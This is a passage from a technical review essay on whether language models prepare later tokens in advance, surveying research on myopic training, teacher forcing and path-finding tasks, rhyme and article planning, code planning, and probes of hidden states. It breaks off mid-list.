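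The third row of the table gives an estimate of how much next-token prediction the ordinary model sacrifices to prepare for later tokens. Wu and colleagues froze the ordinary model and trained a second model that read the first one's earlier states, so it could devote all its computation to the next token. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. The trade was still visible on longer texts, where the myopic model predicted better at the start of a passage, with little earlier computation to draw on, and then quickly fell behind.

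Wu and colleagues continued training each of eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 10 million passages, once normally and once myopically. From the 70-million-parameter model upwards, the gap between the two versions grew with model size, and they judged that pre-caching was no longer negligible in the largest.

Earlier informal experiments at Conjecture, an AI safety company, had suggested the same. The essay on myopia reports that researchers there trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and tuned the training settings separately for each type. Myopic training reduced performance very little at 117 million parameters and more as the models grew. The essay gives no figures and warns readers not to treat the runs as strong evidence.

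The Pythia result also needs caution because those models had already been through ordinary pre-training. The myopic versions first had to lose whatever they had learned about preparing for later tokens, and a larger model may have had more to relearn. All the passages were 64 tokens long, so the experiments don't measure pre-caching over hundreds of tokens. Still, a gap that grows with model size fits other researchers' finding that larger models plan more in rhyme and grammar tasks.

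### What newer experiments add

These models are small and old by current standards, and no one appears to have published a myopic training run on a recent large model. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) came closest to a replication in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, where they trained tiny transformers on 64-token extracts from simple children's stories. The ordinary models reached a loss of 2.53 and the myopic ones 3.29.

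That gap of 0.76 is over six times the gap in GPT-2, even though these models are much smaller, so size can't be the only factor. The texts and methods also differed. Wu and colleagues let later losses train the matrices that turn an earlier hidden state into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues say they block the gradient after that conversion, which cuts more of the training signal and may explain part of the difference.

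Pre-caching hardly mattered for a word's part of speech or grammatical role, which probes could read about equally well from ordinary and myopic models. But it did help the ordinary models learn how far into the original story an extract came from.

Rofin and colleagues identified a third way for a hidden state to acquire information that isn't needed to predict the next token, which they call circuit sharing. It can happen even under myopic training, because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. If a computation is useful at position 40, training will strengthen it, and the model may then also perform it at position 10, where it has no immediate use.

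A model trained on the board game Othello predicted legal moves, and probes could recover the contents of squares that didn't affect which moves were legal next. Predicting the immediate move had no detectable effect on how the model learned those squares. Pre-caching had a positive effect, and circuit sharing had a larger one. Finding information about later events in a hidden state therefore doesn't prove that the model learned it to help predict them.

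Circuit sharing can't fully replace pre-caching. In another of their tasks, the model had to find which tokens most often followed the letter A in a random sequence. This takes two layers, one to mark each token that comes after an A and another to count the marked tokens. The marks don't help predict the next token in the random part of the sequence, and the myopic models never learned the task.

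For a larger model, Rofin and colleagues turned to Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. Retraining it would have cost too much, so they deleted features (directions in the hidden state that tend to stand for one property) and measured the effect on the model's predictions. For each feature, they calculated:

ratio = total change in predictions at later positions / change in the prediction of the immediate next token

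A high ratio suggests that the feature arose mainly through pre-caching. Features for code and other formal text were more common at very high and very low ratios. Steering with the high-ratio features made the model write more code and punctuation. That fits the idea that programs need more preparation than ordinary prose. However, the ratio adds up effects at all later positions, so it doesn't show how far ahead a feature matters.

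Rofin and colleagues then tested whether the same features carry information about the words to come. They trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one from a single hidden state, and used the map's directions to measure how much it relied on each feature. It relied less on high-ratio features than on low-ratio ones. They take this as strong evidence for the breadcrumbs explanation, that a hidden state can predict nearby tokens mainly because similar features are useful for predicting all of them.

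This doesn't rule out pre-caching over longer distances. A feature that prepares a function call 300 tokens away would be little use for predicting the next six tokens. Preparation also needn't take the form of a prediction. In the artificial task, the stored sine is used to compute later answers but resembles none of them. The result is mainly a reason to be careful with probes, because they can find future words in a model that hasn't done any special work to prepare them.

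### Why pre-training is still consequence-blind

The two-position example also shows why pre-training is still consequence-blind. L2 depends on h1 and on x2, which comes from the training text, but not on the probabilities the model assigned at position 1.

Suppose that half the scripts in the training text import pandas and half import csv. The line after a pandas import is always the same, while the line after a csv import is one of eight equally common lines. If the model gives pandas a probability of q, its average losses are at best:

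at the import = −½ × ln(q) − ½ × ln(1 − q)

at the next line = ½ × 0 + ½ × ln(8) = 1.04

The first loss is lowest at q = 0.5, where it is 0.69, and the second doesn't change with q. The model therefore does best by spreading its probability over the possible next tokens in proportion to how often each would follow.

If the model raised q to 0.9, the loss at the import would rise to 1.20. In scripts the model wrote itself, the average loss at the second line would fall from 1.04 to 0.21, because most of them would import pandas and so be more predictable. Pre-training never measures that benefit, but reinforcement learning can reward it.

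The same reasoning applies to notes a model might leave for itself in its output. A commenter on the essay imagines two predictors, one that outputs the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and another that must output the eleventh, 89, but is too small to compute it alone. The first could write 55.0000000000034, hiding the ninth number, 34, in the decimals, so that the second only had to add 55 and 34. Training discourages this because the extra decimals make the first answer wrong, and the second predictor receives the plain 55 from the data anyway. So preparation that develops in pre-training has to be in the hidden states rather than the wording.

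### When the true text removes the need to look ahead

Supplying the original text at every position, known as teacher forcing, can also stop a model from learning to look ahead. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) raise the concern that a model trained this way may never learn to predict well. They distinguish this from the more familiar worry that small errors accumulate as a model writes. With a 1% chance of error at each token, a 200-token answer contains at least one error more than 85% of the time. But a model with that error rate has still learned to predict well, and checking and revising its output could correct the answer.

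They demonstrate this with a path-finding task. The model sees a list of connections between numbered points. They form a star, with several arms leading out from a central starting point. It also sees the start and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path between them. For example:

```
connections:  5-1  4-7  2-8  9-5  4-9  7-2
start: 4      goal: 1
path:         4  9  5  1
```

From point 4, the path could go to 7 or 9, but only the arm through 9 leads to the goal, 1. Someone solving this by hand could trace the arm backwards from 1 to 5 to 9. Once 9 is written, the rest requires no planning, because 9 leads onward only to 5, and 5 only to 1.

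During training, the model always sees the correct earlier points, so it can learn to predict every point after the first choice by looking up the next connection. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's movements. The first choice can't be looked up, and it is now the only token from which the model could learn to search for the goal. Both a transformer and Mamba, which has a different architecture, failed on new graphs of the same kind as those in training.

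The two-position example helps explain why the later tokens don't help. If x2 makes x3 obvious, L2 will be close to zero whatever h1 contains, so its rate of change with h1 will be close to zero too. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) likewise describes the crucial early decision as getting too little gradient signal. Pre-caching can develop only where the later tokens remain hard to predict from the preceding text.

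Importing a library is partly like taking the first step of the path. After `import pandas`, the model can infer that pandas calls will follow, so training on those calls does less to reward choosing pandas before the import. But a request usually contains direct clues about which libraries are suitable, while nothing about the connections at point 4 favours 9 over 7.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained models to predict several answer tokens at once, without seeing the correct earlier ones. This solved the task in some settings, which supports their diagnosis. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) accepts the result as further evidence against teacher forcing but notes that the method didn't work consistently.

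### How many hidden steps models discover

Teacher forcing can't be the whole explanation, because models still have trouble when the cheat is unavailable. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used the same star-shaped graphs but asked only for the first point after the start, so there were no easy later tokens to copy. The model also had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

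Xu and colleagues defined depth as the number of connections between the start and the goal, so the example above has a depth of 3. They trained each model on graphs of a single depth, with 2 to 10 arms. They counted a model as successful at that depth if it beat random guessing by a clear margin for at least one number of arms. They left out graphs of depth 2 because a model can solve those by naming the point next to the goal.

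| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer's success at depth 3 shows that next-token training can produce some hidden planning, even though it failed completely in the earlier study. But planning depth grew slowly with scale. Going from 1.6 million parameters to GPT-4o added only two steps, although the larger models handled graphs with many arms much better. Giving the small transformer 16 or 32 layers instead of 8 didn't help it reach depth 4.

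During training, the models first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which is no better than guessing among the arms. Then they either improved abruptly to near-perfect accuracy or stayed at chance. In the small transformers that succeeded with three or more arms, attention concentrated on the connections between the goal and the start, and in the clearest cases it moved backwards from the goal layer by layer.

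The models could carry out more steps than they could discover through training. When Xu and colleagues trained large models on graphs of depth 6, 7 or 8, none performed above chance. But models trained at depth 5 performed above chance on deeper graphs, up to depth 8, that were absent from their training data. Many of their wrong answers on these graphs were points on the correct arm, as if they had started tracing back from the goal and stopped too soon.

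The difficulty disappeared when the training answers spelled out the path backwards from the goal, and the large models learned to solve graphs of depth 20 within about 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues then trained the small transformer on written paths and gradually deleted the steps from the answers. The model learned to handle depth 6 without writing any steps, though only on graphs with two arms.

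The exact ceilings are less certain than the overall pattern. GPT-4o had only 100 training examples and the 32-billion-parameter models had 2,000, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might help. At depth 5, Qwen 3-32B succeeded with four or five arms but failed with two, three or ten, while GPT-4o failed only with four arms. A firm limit on ability would be unlikely to produce such irregular results, so chance in training probably played a part. The March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 couldn't be fine-tuned, so its figure is a lower bound on what training might achieve.

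Including easier examples in training made a much larger difference than scale. Xu and colleagues compare their results with earlier work by Saparov and colleagues (2025), who trained small transformers from scratch on a mix of shallow and deep problems. Those models planned almost perfectly over at least 15 hidden steps. Shallow problems reward a short version of the method, which the model can then extend by repeating the same operation. At a fixed depth of 6, a model that can trace back only part of the way scores no better than one that guesses, so the gradient does little to reinforce partial progress.

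Ordinary text probably resembles the mixed training more closely. Some scripts call a library on the line after the import and others call it 300 tokens later, so a model can learn the connection from the short cases first. Depth in these graphs also differs from distance in tokens. Predicting that a script will need pandas may take only one or two steps of inference from the request, however long the script is.

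## Planned words: what interventions show over a line or a sentence

Training rewards preparing for later tokens, but only experiments on a trained model can show whether it prepares a particular word and then uses that preparation. Most of these experiments use text in which a later word constrains the words before it. For example, the second line of a couplet has to end in a rhyme, and the noun in "an accountant" determines the article. The later word is usually no more than about ten tokens away, so researchers can change a hidden state and see the result within a line.

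### Rhyme words at the line break

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They asked it for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, combining the sound of "grab it" with the topic of carrots only when it reached the last word.

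To find these features, they trained a transcoder, an auxiliary model that imitates a transformer's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that treat each position on its own. With h for the input to one MLP, a simple version calculates:

feature activations = f(W_in × h + b_in)

MLP output ≈ W_out × feature activations + b_out

Training keeps most features inactive on any given input, so each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features and traced how they affected one another. Features for the sound of "it" at the end of the first line activated the features for "rabbit" and "habit", which made "rabbit" more likely at the end of the second line.

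This tracing describes the imitation rather than Haiku itself, so the researchers checked it by changing features inside Haiku. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The first three words stayed the same, but "like a starving" became "a powerful", which suits the new ending. The result meets both parts of the definition of planning, because the same features affected the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

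They also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" together and added a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem. This made "green" a likely last word, even though it doesn't rhyme. The change had an effect only at the line break token.

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, reports a 70% success rate for these injections across 25 poems. An injection counted as successful if the injected word appeared in the new line. This rate measures only forward planning, because a line can contain a word without leading up to it.

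The couplet shows that Haiku, a production model, can plan a line in this way, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. They also report that their tracing method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to present.

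### Swapping one planned rhyme for another

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, gives another example. Most of its experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model, and a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers calculate:

J = average rate of change of the final-layer state at position t′ with the state at position t

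The average covers a thousand prompts and every pair of positions where t′ ≥ t. Multiplying a hidden state by J before applying the logit lens helps reveal words that the model is inclined to write later. This helps most in earlier layers, where the logit lens alone works poorly.

Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced the model's representation of "fight" with one of "light", leaving the rest of each hidden state unchanged, the line ended with "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

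The change from "coming" to "morning" is evidence of backward planning, but only over one word. The researchers made the swap at every token position, including the one just before "coming", so the example doesn't show that the state at the line break was responsible. The example is also only one couplet. The paper's larger experiments on internal reasoning involve facts the model infers on the way to a short answer, not text leading up to a planned word.

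The lens can also miss information that a model keeps track of to prepare what it writes. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no character counts appeared in the lens. Swapping the counts did not change the breaks.

### "A" or "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" is a smaller test that researchers can repeat hundreds of times. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and recorded which article each model chose next. All five chose "a" in over 80% of the cases that required it. For "an", only the 14-billion-parameter model passed 80%, and the two smallest models always chose "a".

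The smaller models could often produce the correct later word. In a similar test with "is" and "are", models below 14 billion parameters could work out how many dogs were left but still wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog". They had trouble using the answer early enough to choose the verb.

Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features representing the coming noun, such as *accountant*, at the last token of the prompt. They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the correct article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. When "an" was correct, removing the features made it less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also improved, so they seem to have part of the mechanism. Boosting random features didn't help. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", probably because "a" is the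 usual choice and a model needs the noun mainly to override it.

A simpler explanation is that the vector for *accountant* resembles the vector for "an" and so directly raises the probability of "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the noun features again while holding all other features fixed. Boosting then had a much weaker effect and harmed performance as often as it helped. The noun features therefore work largely through other features, including some that promote a particular article.

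The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is implausible for "is 1 dog left", where they found the same kind of planning. That is a good answer for the verbs, but it doesn't fully rule out the explanation for common pairs of article and noun.

Maar and colleagues tested the choice between "a" and "an" in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote questions for 20 pairs of nouns, such as "eye" and "heart", and used 13 questions per noun to build steering vectors. Steering from "eye" towards "heart" near the end of a question made the models answer "heart" more often, and they also used "a" more often and "an" less often. In all 23 models, steering shifted the articles towards the one that fits the target noun.

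This result can be reconciled with the failure of the small Qwen models, because the two tests use different standards. A model passes Hanna and Ameisen's test only if the correct article is its top choice. Maar and colleagues looked for a change in how often each article appeared, which can happen even in a model that usually gets the article wrong. In small models, the upcoming noun may therefore influence the article, but usually too weakly to overcome the models' preference for "a".

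In both studies, the noun normally comes right after the article, so the planned noun affects only one earlier word. Maar and colleagues also report signs of planning several tokens ahead in a small experiment on Gemma3 27B, Google's open model, in which the verb had to agree with a later answer.

### The rhyme studies side by side

Outside researchers can't repeat the Haiku experiment, because Anthropic hasn't released the model. Several groups have run similar experiments on open models, with results that seem to disagree:

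| Study | Models | Intervention | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppress and inject features for words at the line break | Injected word appears in 70% of cases |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, 1B to 32B | Add a steering vector at the last word of the first line or at the line break | Last word works in all models, line break strongly in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B |
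| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen-3 models, 0.6B to 14B | Change rhyme features at the end of the first line | Rhyme changes in the 8B and 14B models, but with little backward planning |
| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, 0.6B to 70B | Copy hidden states from a run with a different rhyme | Line break matters only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | Suppress and inject rhyme features at each token in turn | Effect peaks at the last token before the rhyme, with none at the line break |
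| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Suppress features for coming words | No planning in the carrot couplet |

The results on forward planning differ less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues used ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", and sampled 1,000 second lines for each condition. When they steered models toward a new rhyme family at a single token, most models rhymed with it about as often as they had rhymed with the original family before steering. The main exceptions were small models that rhymed poorly to begin with.

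Hanna and Ameisen used 985 first lines on 43 topics. Without intervention, the largest Qwen model rhymed about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, they then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for a new one. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and smaller models responded less. The different interventions could explain part of the gap between the two studies, because a steering vector captures the whole average difference between two rhymes, whereas Hanna and Ameisen's rule for identifying rhyme features missed many of them.

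### Last word or line break?

Where the researchers intervene matters more, because a change at the last word of a line may affect only how the model reads that word. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui used one prompt whose first line ended in "dark" and another whose first line ended in "night". In the first layer, they replaced the hidden state at "dark" with the one at "night", and the second line then ended in "light". A first-layer state contains little beyond the word itself, so this was almost the same as editing the prompt.

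The line break is a better place to test for planning, because the token there is the same whatever the rhyme. When Ma and Rui copied the line-break state at every layer, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 67% of runs. The other 13 models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, switched in 7% or fewer. Copying the state at the last word worked in most of the models, which attend back to that word for the rhyme.

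In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, copying the state at the last word worked in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30, just as copying the state at the line break began to work. The effect at the line break peaked at 63% in layer 33, and the rhyme came an average of eight tokens after the line break. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 48% to 78%. A separate steering experiment with far more prompts showed the same pattern.

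Ma and Rui's finding that only one model uses the line break is consistent with that of Maar and colleagues, who found strong effects there in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B. Ma and Rui didn't test any Gemma 2 model. The two papers disagree mostly about what to call the effect at the last word. Maar and colleagues count it as forward planning, while Ma and Rui describe it as conditioning on the rhyme word.

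Jacopin used transcoder features, as Lindsey and colleagues had, and tried the intervention at each token in turn. In one test, Gemma 2 2B had to complete a line beginning "And found a hidden passage" so that it rhymed with "about". Injecting a feature for "around" raised that word's probability from almost zero to 0.457, but only when injected at the last token of the prompt. The effect was greatest at that token in 70% of 136 such tests.

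The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of the Haiku result. According to a correction in July 2026, the line break has no causal effect in either model. In the example, the rhyme is the next word, so the intervention changed a next-token prediction rather than a plan. The paper's title comes from its broader claim that early layers determine a model's answer and no later layer corrects it. That claim is about which layers determine the answer, not how many tokens in advance they do so.

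Jacopin also tried six methods that work on whole hidden states or choose features in other ways, including steering and activation patching. None produced the target word, although this kind of steering works well for Maar and colleagues. Jacopin steered at the end of the prompt rather than at the end of the earlier rhyming line, which probably explains much of the difference. Jacopin's scoring was also stricter, requiring one particular word to become the model's top choice rather than any word from a rhyme family.

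### How attention carries the rhyme

Three of the studies looked for the attention heads involved. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui found five heads, in layers 28 and 30, that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. They tested this route in two steps:

1. Run the original prompt with only the last word's hidden state replaced, and record what the five heads write at the line break.
2. Run the original prompt again without that replacement, and insert the recorded outputs at the line break.

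Changing a selected set of attention heads together produced the new rhyme in 57% of runs, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at the line break. Changing random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did changing any single head.

The two heads that Maar and colleagues identified in Gemma2 9B then carry the rhyme from the end of the first line into the second. They attend to the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line, but they significantly affect the next token at only a few positions, usually near the end. They contribute little to the choice of answers and articles in the question test, so the model appears to use separate mechanisms for the two tasks.

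Jacopin measured how attention in Gemma 2 2B changed when the rhyme features changed, and found that one head in layer 21 responded most. This is weaker evidence than patching would give, because a head can respond to an intervention without passing on its effect. The measurement also came from just one prompt for each of two transcoders.

### Do the words in between lead up to the rhyme?

The studies disagree most about backward planning. Maar and colleagues measured it by having a model write the second line of a couplet, then removing the first line and the last word of the second, and asking the model to supply that word again. If the remaining words lead towards the rhyme, the model should often choose a word from the same rhyme family even without the first line. Every model did so more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary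 lines led to the original one.

In one couplet, after a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards an "-ight" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The last five words changed, and the new words leading up to "light" fit it.

Hanna and Ameisen compared a second line that Qwen-3 wrote while steered towards a new rhyme with one it wrote without steering. They removed the last word from each line and had the model complete both while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had been leading up to that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often there. It produced the rhyme at about the same rate in both lines, so they concluded that Qwen-3 does little backward planning in couplets.

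The difference between these tests could explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and left the steering on, which pushed the model strongly towards the new rhyme and left little room for the words before it to have an effect. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes their test more sensitive to clues in the second line.

However, their test doesn't show how early those clues appear. A line ending "in the" makes "night" a likely next word, even if the model began preparing for "night" only two tokens earlier. Above-chance scores are therefore compatible with the mechanism Hanna and Ameisen traced in the larger Qwen models. In these models, the rhyme has little influence on how the second line begins. About halfway through, features that signal the approaching end of a line activate, and attention then moves information about the rhyme over from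 the first line.

Hanna and Ameisen found some planning over short phrases. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", became active a few tokens before the model wrote the word. When they added such features while models continued 100 extracts from simple children's stories, the models often wrote the corresponding word. The larger models more often built a suitable phrase around it, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". The results depended heavily on how strongly the features were added.

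Ma and Rui's patching experiment can't settle the question because they measured only whether the rhyme changed, and their prompts already included the first few words of the second line.

Nainani and colleagues, whose strict test requires changes to both the rhyme and the words before it, tried the carrot couplet on Gemma-2-2B. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They checked every word of this line and found none that passed the test, as the features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word. Haiku's line would fail the same test at its first word, which is "His" with or without the "rabbit" features, but it would pass at the fourth, where "like" changes to "a". The strictness of the test therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two models.

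The tools may explain part of the contrast. They had about 16,000 features per layer, or roughly 400,000 in total, compared with 30 million for Haiku. A plan for "habit" could have gone undetected if none of those features represented it clearly. Still, Gemma-2-2B is a very small model, and weaker planning in it would fit the trend that Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen both report, in which smaller models show weaker planning.

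### Short programs

Nainani and colleagues applied the same test to 60 tasks from Mostly Basic Programming Problems, or MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. All 60 were tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B (the version trained further to follow requests) could solve. For a given next token, they found the features that mattered most to its prediction and kept those that also promoted some later token in the program. They then suppressed these features and let the model write the rest again. Three of the cases they classified as planning were:

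| Task | Where the feature is first active | Planned token | Distance | Code after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort pairs by their second value | At "sorted" | The "1" in `x[1]` | 11 tokens | Closes the bracket without saying what to sort by |
| Find a tetrahedral number | At "find", in the prompt | The "2" in `(n+2)` | Over 160 tokens | Replaces the formula with an incorrect recursive one |
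| Form the largest number from some digits | At the tab before the first line of code | "sort" | About 3 tokens | Starts with `max_num =` and never sorts |

The second case is almost certainly not long-range planning, although it looks like it. The prompt opens with a standard introduction and "find" is its 18th token, so "find" appears to come before the words "tetrahedral number". Attention can't draw on later positions, so the hidden state at "find" can't contain a plan for a formula the prompt hasn't yet asked for. Suppressing features for "2" there may have changed how the model processed the rest of the task. The model could still have prepared the "2" in features nearer the formula, but over a much shorter distance.

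The sorting case is more convincing. By the word "sorted", the model had read the whole request, including the instruction to use the second value, which has index 1 because Python counts from zero. Without the "1" features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing a comma. The comma makes sense only if a sorting rule follows.

Of the 60 tasks, the model planned in 13 and improvised in 11. The other 36 received neither label. Nainani and colleagues found no clear rule for when the model planned, and the model could switch between planning and improvising within one program.

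The base model, which has had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If its six failures had fallen at random across the 24 tasks, all six would be planning tasks only about 1.3% of the time. But the planning tasks may also have been harder in ways unrelated to planning.

Interventions on the failures help show what went wrong. On the tetrahedral task, the base model had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign from an incorrect formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features led it to the correct answer. On the largest-number task, the base model prepared to use "max" rather than sorting. Nainani and colleagues conclude that base models already plan and that instruction tuning helps them choose better plans. Maar and colleagues also found stronger planning in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions.

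### From ten tokens to several hundred

Together, these experiments are strong evidence that some models prepare a specific word several tokens early and that this preparation helps produce the word. The evidence that the preparation also shapes the words in between is good for Haiku's couplet, for articles and for a few short stretches of code, but weaker for couplets in open models.

A program that imports pandas 300 tokens before using it differs from these cases in structure as well as length. In a couplet, the rhyme has a fixed place and must follow a precise rule, and the line break is a natural point at which to prepare it. The first call to a library has no fixed place in a program, and many different calls might suit the task.

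The couplets also show that a model can get a later word right by looking back at earlier text, as most of the Qwen and Llama models did. A model writing a long program can likewise look back at the request and the import line, so it can make a correct call at token 300 without having planned it at token 10. The code in between makes such a plan even less necessary, because each line narrows what can sensibly follow. The roughly seven tokens between a couplet's line break and its rhyme narrow the options much less.

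The available tools are better suited to studying single words than the structure of a program. A rhyme or an index number corresponds to one token, and a transcoder may have a feature for it, but a program's structure may not correspond to any one token. Jacopin searched 2.5 million transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B for ones specific to types of code and found none, although the same transcoder had features for many individual rhyme words.

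None of this rules out planning over longer distances. Attention can read a state from 300 tokens back as well as one from eight tokens back. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan separately for each common task where planning improves their predictions, and imports are common. But showing that a model plans its library calls hundreds of tokens ahead would take a causal test like the patching experiment outlined for import lines, and none of these studies ran one over that distance.

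## What can be read from a model's state hundreds of tokens early

Nearly all the evidence for planning more than a line or a sentence ahead comes from probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state. A probe may score highly because the model has a plan or because the request already revealed how the response would end. Several studies probe the last token of the prompt, which tests whether the model has already worked out something the prompt implies, in a form the probe can read.

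### Length, steps and answers before the first word

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, probed prompts for six properties of answers that the model had not begun to write:

| Property | Prompts | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | General requests | No correlation |
| Number of reasoning steps | Maths problems | No correlation |
| Animal in a story | An opening sentence, to continue with one more | 25% |
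| Option chosen | Multiple-choice questions, to answer after one short sentence of explanation | 20% |
| Whether the answer is right | Harder multiple-choice questions, to answer after an analysis | 50% |
| Whether the model's verdict is true | Statements to discuss and then accept or reject | 50% |

The researchers used four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The models always wrote the most probable token, so each prompt had only one answer. The researchers tested the probes, small neural networks with one hidden layer, on prompts the probes had not been trained on.

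Every probe did better than guessing, for both base and instruction-tuned models. The predicted lengths and step counts followed the true ones closely in the instruction-tuned models and less closely in the base models. Probes trained on one set of prompts did worse on another set for the same task, but still better than guessing.

Dong and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on the length and story tasks. Within each family, larger models gave better predictions, but a large model from one family didn't necessarily beat a smaller one from another.

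Predicting a model's answer better than guessing is weak evidence of planning, though, because the prompt alone can make the answer predictable. One of the multiple-choice questions asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, and offers "populated areas" among the options. A reader could predict the model's answer without access to its hidden states. Similarly, a long maths problem suggests many steps, and a broad question suggests a long reply. Larger models may also respond to similar requests more consistently, which would make their answers easier to predict whether or not they plan more.

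Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers in tokens. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the true lengths, and most instruction-tuned models did only slightly better, far below the probes. The models therefore can't readily report these lengths. But the probes were trained on many examples of real lengths, while the models were given a few at most. A fairer comparison for the probes would be a classifier trained on the same examples but given only the text of the prompt.

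The distance varies a good deal between tasks. A reply to a general request can run to hundreds of tokens, but the animal and the chosen option usually appear within a sentence or so, about as far ahead as the rhymes in a couplet.

Dong and colleagues followed the signal through the response for the tasks on stories and right answers. The probes did well at the start, worse in the middle and better again near the end. The researchers suggest that a model first outlines its answer, then attends to local wording, and finally settles the details. The dip could also come from reusing probes trained at the end of the prompt, which would miss the same information if the model might keep it in a different form mid-sentence. They leave open whether any of these signals influences what the model writes.

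### Whether code will work, before the model writes it

Di Cicco (2026) applied the same idea to programs in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. Qwen3-4B-Instruct attempted 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of algorithmic programming problems, and passed the tests for 40% of them on its first attempt. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt predicted which attempts would pass with an AUC of 0.881, meaning it had an 88.1% chance of scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure.

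Long prompts tend to describe harder problems, and prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. Di Cicco therefore removed the linear effect of length from every dimension of the hidden state. The probe still reached an AUC of 0.842, so it relied on more than length.

That something could be difficulty, since the tasks range from easy to hard and Di Cicco didn't control for this. As an invented example, if the tasks were split evenly into easy, medium and hard, and the model solved 90%, 30% and 5% of them respectively, the overall pass rate would be 42%, close to the real one. A predictor based only on these three difficulty levels would then have an AUC of 0.89.

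The model's attempts at repair suggest that failure depended mostly on the task. After each of the 266 failures, the model received its own code and the error message and could try again up to four times. It recovered on only 20 tasks. Most of the others were probably too hard for this model, at least within the limit of 1,024 tokens per attempt.

All first attempts at a task start from the same hidden state, so a probe at the end of the prompt can't distinguish sampled attempts that will succeed from those that will fail. At best, it can estimate how often the model succeeds at that task. A model could represent that it rarely solves such problems without having prepared any of the program.

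### What a paragraph break carries

A paragraph break, like the line break in a couplet, is a natural place to look for preparation because the model has finished one topic and not yet started the next. In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) found that copying the hidden states at a break into another run carried over significant information about the paragraph that originally followed.

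Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, measured how much. They had Llama-3.2-3B write a million texts and saved its hidden states at the breaks. They then tried to recover each next paragraph in two ways:

- **Continuation.** They gave the model an empty context with nothing but a paragraph break, replaced the hidden states at the break with the saved ones, and let it write up to 128 tokens.
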